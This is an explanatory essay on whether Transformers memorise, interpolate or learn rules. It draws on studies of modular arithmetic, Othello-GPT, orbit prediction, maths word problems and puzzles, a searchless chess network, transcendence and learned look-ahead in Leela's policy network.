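Simple interpolation between neighbours can't always give the right answer either. Modulo 113, 56 + 57 equals 0, but the neighbouring sums 56 + 56 and 56 + 58 equal 112 and 1, which average 56.5.

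Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does instead. Theirs had a single layer, and they trained it on 30% of the addition table, about 3,800 sums. The network represents each number as an angle, or rather as the sine and cosine of an angle. To add two numbers a and b, it adds their angles, using identities familiar from school trigonometry such as

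$$\cos(wa+wb)=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. With a single k, the runners-up come very close, so the network uses several values of k at once and adds up the scores. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows why this helps. In the example below, a = 7 and b = 8, so the right answer is 3.

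| Candidate | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All other candidates total zero or less. The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the weights and tested whether the network relied on them. When they deleted the few values of k that the network used, performance collapsed. When they instead deleted everything else from the final scores, performance improved slightly.

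The network had to construct a circle, which is the structure of modular addition, from unordered symbols. A defender of the interpolation version could say that the network still interpolates, only around this circle instead of along a line. If interpolation includes building the right space to interpolate in, it no longer conflicts with learning a rule.

The network first memorised the training answers, then built up the trigonometric method while those answers were still stored, and finally lost the stored answers. It had capacity to spare, since the training answers came to about 26,000 bits and it had more than 200,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights and so favours one compact method over thousands of separately stored answers. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that generalisation began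 once the data exceeded the network's capacity. Training can therefore push a network from memorising to generalising in more than one way.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move, using 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of the squares played, with no rules or description of the board.

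The network's top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. To check whether it was just repeating games from its training data, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, trained a new network, and tested it on games with that opening. The new network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a small separate network trained to predict a given fact from the internal vectors. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

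A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers changed the internal vectors partway through a pass, until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and let the remaining layers run. The predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position. Without the change, the predictions averaged about 2.7 errors against the same altered board. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. Because no training example contains such a board, recall is an implausible explanation for the result, and interpolation is a strained one.

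This is evidence of a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, which the network uses to produce its output. But the representation isn't perfect. With an error rate of 1.7% per square, only about one board in three would be right on all 64 squares if the errors were independent. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also cites a later analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT, many local rules that each handle part of the task.

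Vafa and colleagues ran a different test on their own Othello network. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled new move sequences. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect, the Transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained network of the same design did no worse, scoring 0.71 and 0.84.

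The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. That makes sense, since it was trained only to predict moves. Random labels are a harsh test, though, because they don't depend on anything about the board. When the new task was to decide which player had more discs, training on Othello games raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The network had learned a good deal about the board, but mostly what it needed to find legal moves.

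### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained those ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to far more than planets. The researchers asked whether a Transformer that predicts orbits would also learn the law that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million weights on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It could continue orbits in new solar systems very accurately. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stopped moving.

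They then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a new task, to output the force between planet and sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

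For comparison, the researchers applied the same search to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it found Newton's law every time. That method averaged the forces in the two most similar known cases. Interpolation was therefore enough here given the right variables, which the network apparently lacked.

Part of the test looks unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the network could hardly infer a light planet's mass from positions, because that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues tried to allow for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In another experiment they used pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but neither change improved the results.

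They also tested three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. The models were given ten known values for each system, with no hint that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so the difficulty was presumably in recognising that it applied.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices that are easy to change. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Neighbouring intervals therefore started out as unrelated symbols, and the network had to learn their order. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this order only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

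They made three changes. They entered coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back attention could reach. With a long attention window, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it, but with a short one it developed internal representations of the force. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions determine the next one if the time steps are short, so a network limited to recent positions has little else to base its prediction on.

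This is good evidence that a Transformer can find the Newtonian description, but weaker evidence that it would do so unaided, because the researchers knew the law and chose the window to suit it. Their data was also simpler, since every system had a sun of the same mass. Even the long-window network used a rule, Kepler's ellipses, which are a real regularity of nature but not the one that yields forces.

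### Word problems and disc puzzles

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, lost less than one percentage point.

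A second change lowered accuracy far more. The researchers added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

When a problem's numbers are changed, a model can't solve it by recalling a memorized answer, and the best models coped with this change. Nearly every number matters in ordinary school problems, so a model that always uses every number will usually be right, but this shortcut fails on the problem with the smaller kiwis.

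Shojaee and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested models on puzzles that they could make larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. The models wrote long chains of thought, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and 25 attempts at each size. The table gives some results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

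| Puzzle | Size | Moves needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 discs | 31 | Almost always solved |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10 discs | 1,023 | First error often around move 100 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 12 discs | 4,095 | First error before move 50 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 | Not solved |

In all four puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues tested, the models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became hard enough. Near that point, the models wrote shorter chains of thought than they had for easier versions, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models lack generalisable reasoning.

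In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits largely to the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment had counted models as failing when they did not solve impossible puzzles. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. He also argued that models cut long lists of moves short, and quoted output in which one wrote that it was doing so. When he asked instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledged he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

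In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and kept their conclusion. Models had already failed at three pairs, which has a solution, and with eight discs they made their first error around move 40 of 255, well before any length limit. The researchers also replied that a program for such a well-known puzzle is probably in the training data. That is a fair point, and it means neither side's test distinguishes knowing the procedure from remembering it.

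Occasional errors in execution explain some of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of moves right will finish 31 moves without error 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. But a constant error rate wouldn't make a model go wrong sooner with 12 discs than with 10, nor would it explain a failure within 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, success depended on having seen similar examples, as the interpolation version predicts.

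The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. The exact points where they failed are weak evidence of where the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

### Rules in some places, shortcuts in others

A network need not work the same way on every input. What it learns depends on what training can reach most easily with the data. For clock arithmetic, one compact method covers the whole table, and weight decay penalizes storing thousands of separate answers. For orbits, continuing an ellipse already gives nearly perfect predictions, so training doesn't push the network to represent force. For school problems, using every number is simple and seldom wrong.

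One network can contain both a rule and a substitute for it, as the network of Nanda and colleagues did midway through training. Questions that resemble the training data can't reveal which one the network is using, because both give the same answers there. Telling them apart requires questions where their answers differ, such as one about a board that no game can reach or one that mentions the irrelevant size of a kiwi. Chess suits such tests because strange positions are easy to construct.

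Transformers do more than recall their training data exactly. Their weights have too little room to store all of it, and they answer correctly on cases that researchers withheld from training. They do recall some facts and often-repeated passages exactly. They can also learn rules, and clock arithmetic is a clear example. The view that they interpolate between training examples is still partly right, because large language models often do better the closer a question is to their training data, even when they have read the relevant rule. The extent of this dependence is hard for outsiders to measure, because developers seldom publish the training data needed to check how close the nearest example was.

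Little of this evidence counts against the Transformer architecture in particular. Vafa and colleagues found that four other network designs also had weak results in the Othello test with random labels. But in one of their tasks, which required keeping track of a position on a short line while moving left and right, the Transformer consistently did worse than the recurrent and related designs. This fits with the trouble Transformers have in tracking a changing state.

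## How did a Transformer learn grandmaster-level chess without search?

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by search, generating possible future moves and comparing where they lead. A Transformer that judges a position in a single pass cannot do this explicitly. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a search program's strength such a network could acquire by learning to predict the program's evaluations. Whether something like search happens inside the network's layers is a separate question.

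### Fifteen billion verdicts

The team downloaded 10 million games that people played on Lichess, a free chess website, in February 2023. It used them mainly as a source of realistic positions, and had about 530 million after removing duplicates. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the move's value. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The team published the collection as ChessBench.

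Stockfish expresses its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of c centipawns into a win percentage with Lichess's standard formula:

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An even position counts as 50%, a one-pawn advantage as 59% and a three-pawn advantage as 75%. Any forced checkmate counts as 100%.

They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained the network to predict the right bin. This resembles next-token prediction with a vocabulary of 128 tokens. The main difference is that the training target also gives some weight to neighbouring bins, so a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. The largest network had 270 million weights and was trained for a little under three passes through the data.

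### From a position to a move

Suppose White has opened with a crude attack, putting a pawn on e4, a bishop on c4 and the queen on h5. The bishop and queen both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. Black has answered with a pawn to e5 and a knight to c6, and now has 28 legal moves. Moving the other knight to f6 is a natural way to attack the queen, but it loses immediately because the queen takes the pawn on f7 with checkmate.

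The program writes the position as 77 tokens, one for each of the 64 squares and the rest for details such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. It adds a token for one possible move and runs the network once. The network outputs a probability for each bin. The program multiplies each bin's win percentage by its probability and adds up the results to get the move's expected value. After doing this for all 28 legal moves, it plays the one with the highest value. The numbers in this table are invented.

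| Black's move | Main probabilities | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn to g6, blocking the queen's path to f7 | 0.3 at 53.5%, 0.5 at 54.3%, 0.2 at 55.1% | 54.2% |
| Queen to e7, guarding f7 | 0.6 at 51.2%, 0.4 at 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Knight to f6, attacking the queen | 0.9 at 0.4%, 0.1 at 1.2% | 0.5% |

Stockfish finds the checkmate by trying out White's replies. The network's input doesn't include those replies or the position after Black's move, so its 16 layers have to use the current position to compute a number that reflects the checkmate.

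The model computes each value in a single pass, but choosing a move takes one pass for each legal move, typically about 30 in total. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this kind of player as emulating "a search of depth 1". That fairly describes the outer program, although it only compares the values and never evaluates the opponent's reply.

### How well it plays

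Elo ratings measure playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, but only if both ratings come from the same pool of players. In Lichess blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes, the largest network had a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right.

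The researchers also ran their own tournament, with 400 games between each pair of players. The table includes AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Both engines normally combine a network with search, but the researchers also tested each engine's value network without search, using it to score the position after each legal move.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
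| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
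| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest Transformer therefore rates 412 points below its teacher. The standard Elo formula turns this into an expected score:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(2711-2299)/400}}\approx 0.085$$

In a match of 100 games, with a draw worth half a point, the Transformer would score about 8.5 points.

The largest network is rated 2299 both in the tournament and against programs on Lichess, but the two ratings aren't independent. A tournament only measures differences between players, so the researchers fixed its scale by giving the network its Lichess rating. The 2895 rating comes from games against people, so it doesn't show that the network is stronger than its teacher.

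The network's Lichess rating was almost 600 points higher against people than against programs, for several possible reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game. Programs may also punish mistakes more reliably. The two pools of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Chess masters who reviewed the games for the team found that in most of the losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop, and a simple pawn move then trapped the bishop.

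The "grandmaster-level" claim rests on a rating from 174 blitz games against humans. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) write "master" instead. They point out that online ratings run well above those from games played over a physical board, and that nobody has tested networks of this kind at classical time controls, where players have hours to think. The only other result against a human that they found is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which reports that one of Leela's networks beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0. "Master" seems the safer description, and that level is still remarkable for a program that doesn't explicitly look ahead.

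### Could it have looked the answers up?

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. A network that could only look up positions would solve about 1% of the puzzles, plus a few by luck, whereas the largest network solved 95%. For ordinary games, 14.7% of the test positions were also in the training data, mostly from the first few moves.

The network couldn't store a lookup table either. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight in smaller Transformers. At that rate, 270 million weights can store just under a billion bits. The 15.3 billion values would need about 16 times as much, even at one bit each.

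Ruoss and colleagues conclude from the small overlap that memorisation can't explain the results. The overlap does rule out exact recall, but not interpolation between similar boards. They counted only identical positions as overlapping, so two boards that differ by one irrelevant pawn count as different. The puzzles also come from the same website as the training games, and the same tactical patterns recur often in both.

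But interpolating between boards that merely look alike would often go wrong. In the example above, if White's bishop stood one square away, on d3 instead of c4, the knight move to f6 would be excellent, because the queen would have no support on f7 and taking the pawn would lose the queen. If the network interpolates, it must do so in a learned space that separates these two boards and groups positions by what matters tactically. The network that learned clock arithmetic built this kind of space when it arranged numbers around a circle. Separate tests are needed to show how well the chess network's space works for positions unlike those in its training data.

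### What made the difference

Bigger networks and more games both helped. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions. This problem disappeared with 100,000 games or more.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers trained many versions of the 9-million-weight network on a million games, changing one thing at a time. Each row below is a separate experiment, so small differences between rows mean little.

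| What they varied | Share of puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| What the network predicts | Value of each move 83.3%, value of the position 77.5%, best move only 65.7% |
| Number of layers | 2: 54.7%, 4: 40.5%, 8: 79.5%, 16: 81.3%, 32: 79.5% |
| Stockfish's time per move | 0.05 s: 84.0%, 0.1 s: 85.4%, 0.2 s: 84.3%, 0.5 s: 83.3% |
| How often each position appears | All equally often 83.3%, as often as in real games 49.9% |
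| Architecture | Transformer 83.3%, convolutional network 17.3% |

Predicting the value of each move worked best mostly because it gives about 30 training examples per position instead of one. When the researchers trained all three versions on the same number of examples, predicting move values and predicting position values produced almost equal playing strength. Predicting only the best move remained about 250 Elo points behind. A best-move label doesn't include how good that move is or how bad the alternatives are.

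The researchers kept the number of weights constant when they varied the depth, so the deeper networks were narrower. Performance levelled off at around 16 layers, so extra layers alone did not close the gap to Stockfish at this size. This is consistent with the theorems about depth, which concern inputs of growing length. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that a training run can go wrong for reasons unrelated to depth.

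Giving Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate positions did not clearly improve the small network trained on its evaluations. The network was apparently too weak to benefit from more accurate evaluations, though a larger one might.

How often each position appeared in the training data had one of the largest effects on performance. Real games repeat the same opening positions, and a network trained on positions in those proportions solved far fewer puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that variety in the data made the difference. The stronger network was trained on each common opening position only a handful of times, which is another reason to doubt that its strength comes from stored openings.

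Most of these comparisons rely on puzzles, which are an imperfect guide to playing strength. The largest Transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was rated 171 Elo points lower in the tournament. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one of Leela's networks further on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles than any other version they tried but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play.

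### Help from outside the network

The training data contains the results of 15.3 billion searches. The experiment therefore shows that a Transformer can learn much of what search produces, but not that it could have discovered good chess without search. The network is also not especially efficient. On the same type of chip, the largest network took 57 milliseconds per position on average, while Leela with search took 116 milliseconds and was rated 559 points higher.

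During games, the program around the network also makes two corrections. The first handles the rule that a game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network's input doesn't include earlier moves, so the program checks whether a move would cause a third repetition and, if so, sets that move's value to 50%.

The second correction uses Stockfish. Because every forced checkmate counts as 100%, a checkmate in three moves and one in five fall into the same bin. When several plans win, the network may switch between them from move to move and never finish the game. When the five best moves all have values above 99%, the program therefore checks this with Stockfish and then plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

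In the terms of the first section, this is a harness that includes a search engine. This matters less than it sounds, since Stockfish plays only when the network has already reached an overwhelmingly won position. But it helps convert those positions into wins, and Ruoss and colleagues don't report a rating without it. A strict reading of "without search" would exclude Stockfish's moves.

### Other networks that play without search

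Convolutional networks can also play strong chess without search. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, and its value network rated 1992 without search, close to the 2025 of the smallest Transformer. The comparison isn't clean, because AlphaZero's network had three times as many weights and learned from self-play instead of Stockfish's evaluations. The convolutional network that scored 17.3% updates each square from its immediate neighbours and needs many layers to connect distant ones. But Ruoss and colleagues did little tuning of it and expected a more specialised design to do much better.

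Leela's value network scored 2418, higher than any of the DeepMind Transformers. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but it was probably a Transformer too. They give its size as 15 blocks with 768 filters, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a Leela network from the same T82 series as a Transformer with 15 layers and vectors of 768 entries. Leela's score is therefore better read as a second success for Transformers than as strong evidence for other architectures.

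Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains why the project gave up convolution. The older convolutional networks had trouble with ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. Attention connects any two squares in a single layer.

Monroe and Chalmers trained a Transformer with 243 million weights for Leela, about the size of DeepMind's largest. It uses one token per square and learned from 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself using search. It was trained to predict each game's final result and the search's distribution over moves, so it can both evaluate a position and suggest a move in one pass.

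| Player | Passes per move | Elo | Relative computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, 270 million weights | One per legal move | 2299 | 33 |
| Leela's Transformer, evaluating positions | One per legal move | 2385 | 20 |
| Leela's Transformer, choosing directly | One | 2347 | 1 |

The player in the last row resolves the doubt about "a search of depth 1" because it processes the position once and outputs a move. It meets even the strictest reading of "a Transformer alone" and is slightly stronger than the DeepMind network.

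Part of the improvement seems to come from how the network represents the board. In text, nearby tokens are usually the most relevant to each other, but a bishop in one corner of the board can determine what happens in the opposite corner. Monroe and Chalmers compared three ways of encoding the squares' positions in a small network. The best one learns a separate relationship for every pair of squares. A network using it predicted the search's preferred move 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a network that only learned a vector for each square. Doubling the size of the network would have added about 1.5 points. The Leela network also had far more training games than DeepMind's, so the board representation can't explain all of the improvement.

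*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets these relationships change with the chess position. It criticises the DeepMind network for a position encoding that weakens attention between opposite corners of the board. Ruoss and colleagues say they used learned position vectors, to which this criticism doesn't apply, though such vectors were the weakest of the three methods in the earlier comparison.

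Monroe and Chalmers analyse one position that helps test whether their network only interpolates between similar boards. The network gives its highest probability, 37%, to a move that traps White's rook, whose retreat is blocked by one of White's own pawns. When they removed that pawn, the trap no longer worked and the move's probability fell to under 5%. The network's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 40% to 17%, even though White now had one pawn fewer. Averaging over similar-looking boards would be unlikely to produce this result, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

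In another position, the network correctly rated a draw the most likely result, while Stockfish's evaluation still showed an easy win for one side after it had examined 11 billion positions. Such cases are exceptions. Leela's value network gained 440 rating points with search in the DeepMind tournament, and the best engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on the scale of a separate computer-chess rating list.

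### Outplaying the players it learned from

The DeepMind network stayed well below its teacher, but a network can sometimes outplay the players it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers with 50 million weights to continue the written records of Lichess games, one character at a time. The networks had no board, no rules and no information about which moves were good. One network trained only on players rated up to 1000 and another only on players rated up to 1300, and both reached a rating of around 1500. A third, trained only on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players.

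The researchers call it transcendence when a model outperforms everyone who produced its training data. The cause, in their account, is that choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the best move, while the rest make four different mistakes, each with a share of 10%. A network that imitates them perfectly gives the same probabilities. If the program picks moves in those proportions, it finds the best move 60% of the time, like the players. But it can also sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written τ:

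$$p_\tau(m)=\frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'}p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, the probabilities don't change. With τ = 0.5, the program squares each probability before rescaling, and the best move's probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90%. As τ approaches zero, the program plays the best move every time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a low temperature is necessary. At temperature τ = 1, the network's average result equals the average of its players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. Their chess networks likewise surpassed their players only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, as one would expect if players of this level mostly lose through occasional blunders.

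The mistakes also have to differ from player to player. If 60% of players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the network repeat it every time. This may be why the third network failed. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In common positions, the moves of the group rated up to 1500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups, although three datasets are thin evidence for a general rule. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors in this way is no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

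*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from, and tests them on facts about invented people and places instead of chess. Majority voting, which the paper calls "skill denoising", is one of the three. When a model learned from 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, it got over 80% right.

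In "skill selection", the model learns from whoever knows the subject. For two experts a and b, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where r is how well an expert answers question x and g is the expert's share of the training text about it. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for medicine and the same for law. A model that copies the text in proportion will be right 78% of the time in both fields, while each expert averages 60%. If both write equally about everything, the second factor is zero and the advantage disappears.

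"Skill generalization" means answering questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, so the model has to combine the two facts to say where the company's founder was born. This was much harder. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to occur together. Training on more examples of combined facts helped, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%.

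The DeepMind network had a single teacher, Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can transcend a single expert whose mistakes are random, but Stockfish's mistakes at 50 milliseconds are probably not random. They come from lines of play it had no time to examine, and similar positions are likely to cause similar errors. The network's own errors were also so much larger than Stockfish's that there was little to gain from correcting Stockfish's.

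Reinforcement learning can in principle take a network past its teacher without relying on a vote. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a version of Leela's Transformer, which had learned by imitating search, through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of their puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was unchanged or slightly higher.

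## Does the chess network look ahead or match patterns?

A network that plays master-level chess in a single pass might rely on patterns. It could learn from millions of positions that a knight move attacking two pieces at once is usually good, without working out what happens next. It might instead look ahead, which means representing a later move somewhere in its layers and using it to choose the current one. Search goes further and compares several lines of play.

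Playing strength alone can't show whether the network looks ahead or matches patterns, because both methods can produce the same move. Researchers have therefore examined the internal calculations of Leela's policy network, the part of the engine that gives every legal move a probability. Leela suits this work because its weights are public and it keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares in every layer.

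### Probing, patching and ablation

Probes, which recovered the board from Othello-GPT's internal vectors, also work on chess networks. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), McGrath and colleagues used them to find that AlphaZero represents whether a player still has both bishops, most clearly in its middle to late layers.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers alter a position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that a different move is best, and run the network on both versions. They then rerun the original position, but replace the vector at one square in one layer with the vector from the altered version. If the right move becomes much less probable, the replaced vector held information the network needed.

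Ablation removes part of a network's computation instead of replacing it. For instance, setting a single attention weight to zero stops information from moving from one square to another in that head, without directly changing anything else in the network.

Researchers usually measure the effect of patching and ablation in log odds:

$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%.

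### A knight sacrifice and a checkmate

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied all three methods to a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

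The researchers wanted positions where simple patterns would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that Leela solved but that a tiny network with 390,000 weights did poorly on. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles. For patching, they looked for small changes to the board that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the tiny network's.

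In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the altered square. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) became important, and in the late layers, the square of the first move (g6) did. The table converts the main results into probabilities.

| Intervention | Effect on a correct move that starts at 50% |
| --- | --- |
| Patch the third move's square in layer 10 | Falls to 13% on average |
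| Patch whichever of the 61 other squares matters most in layer 10 | Falls to 37% on average |
| Delete one attention weight, linking the third move's square to the first's | Falls below 18% in over 10% of puzzles |
| Delete attention to the third move's square in heads that match the moving piece | Falls to 18% or less in 60% of puzzles |

The single weight in the third row belongs to head L12H12, which often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, yet deleting this one had a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 together.

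The last row concerns heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. Deleting the same connections in heads for other pieces made little difference, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result.

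Given the square of the first move, a probe could also predict the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network of the same design. The selection of puzzles helped, since each had one clear best line that Leela went on to find.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece. In the remaining puzzles, most effects were weaker and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. The researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares lines. They know where the network stores some of the information and some of the routes it takes, but they don't have a full account of the algorithm,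 including how the network determines that a rook on h4 gives checkmate.

The network learned to look ahead without being programmed to. Jenner and colleagues note that it learned by imitating an earlier network's searches, and looking ahead is apparently one way to imitate them well. DeepMind's chess network has a similar design and strength, so it may do something similar, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test it.

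### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same Leela network on longer puzzles. It found that the square of the fifth move influenced the network's choice in most types of puzzle, and it reports that the network processes information up to the seventh move, the player's own fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is thin, because patching its square had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Seven moves is therefore best read as the outer limit of the network's look-ahead.

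The head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move and sometimes the seventh. Its behaviour depended on how the moves' squares were related. It responded most strongly when the opponent captured a piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It responded to this sequence on both moves one to three and moves three to five. This looks more like one reusable procedure than a set of separately learned cases, although a pattern triggers it.

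Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's future moves, but patching the squares involved in those moves had little direct effect on the network's choice. The network may not depend on this information, or it may use it in a spread-out way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

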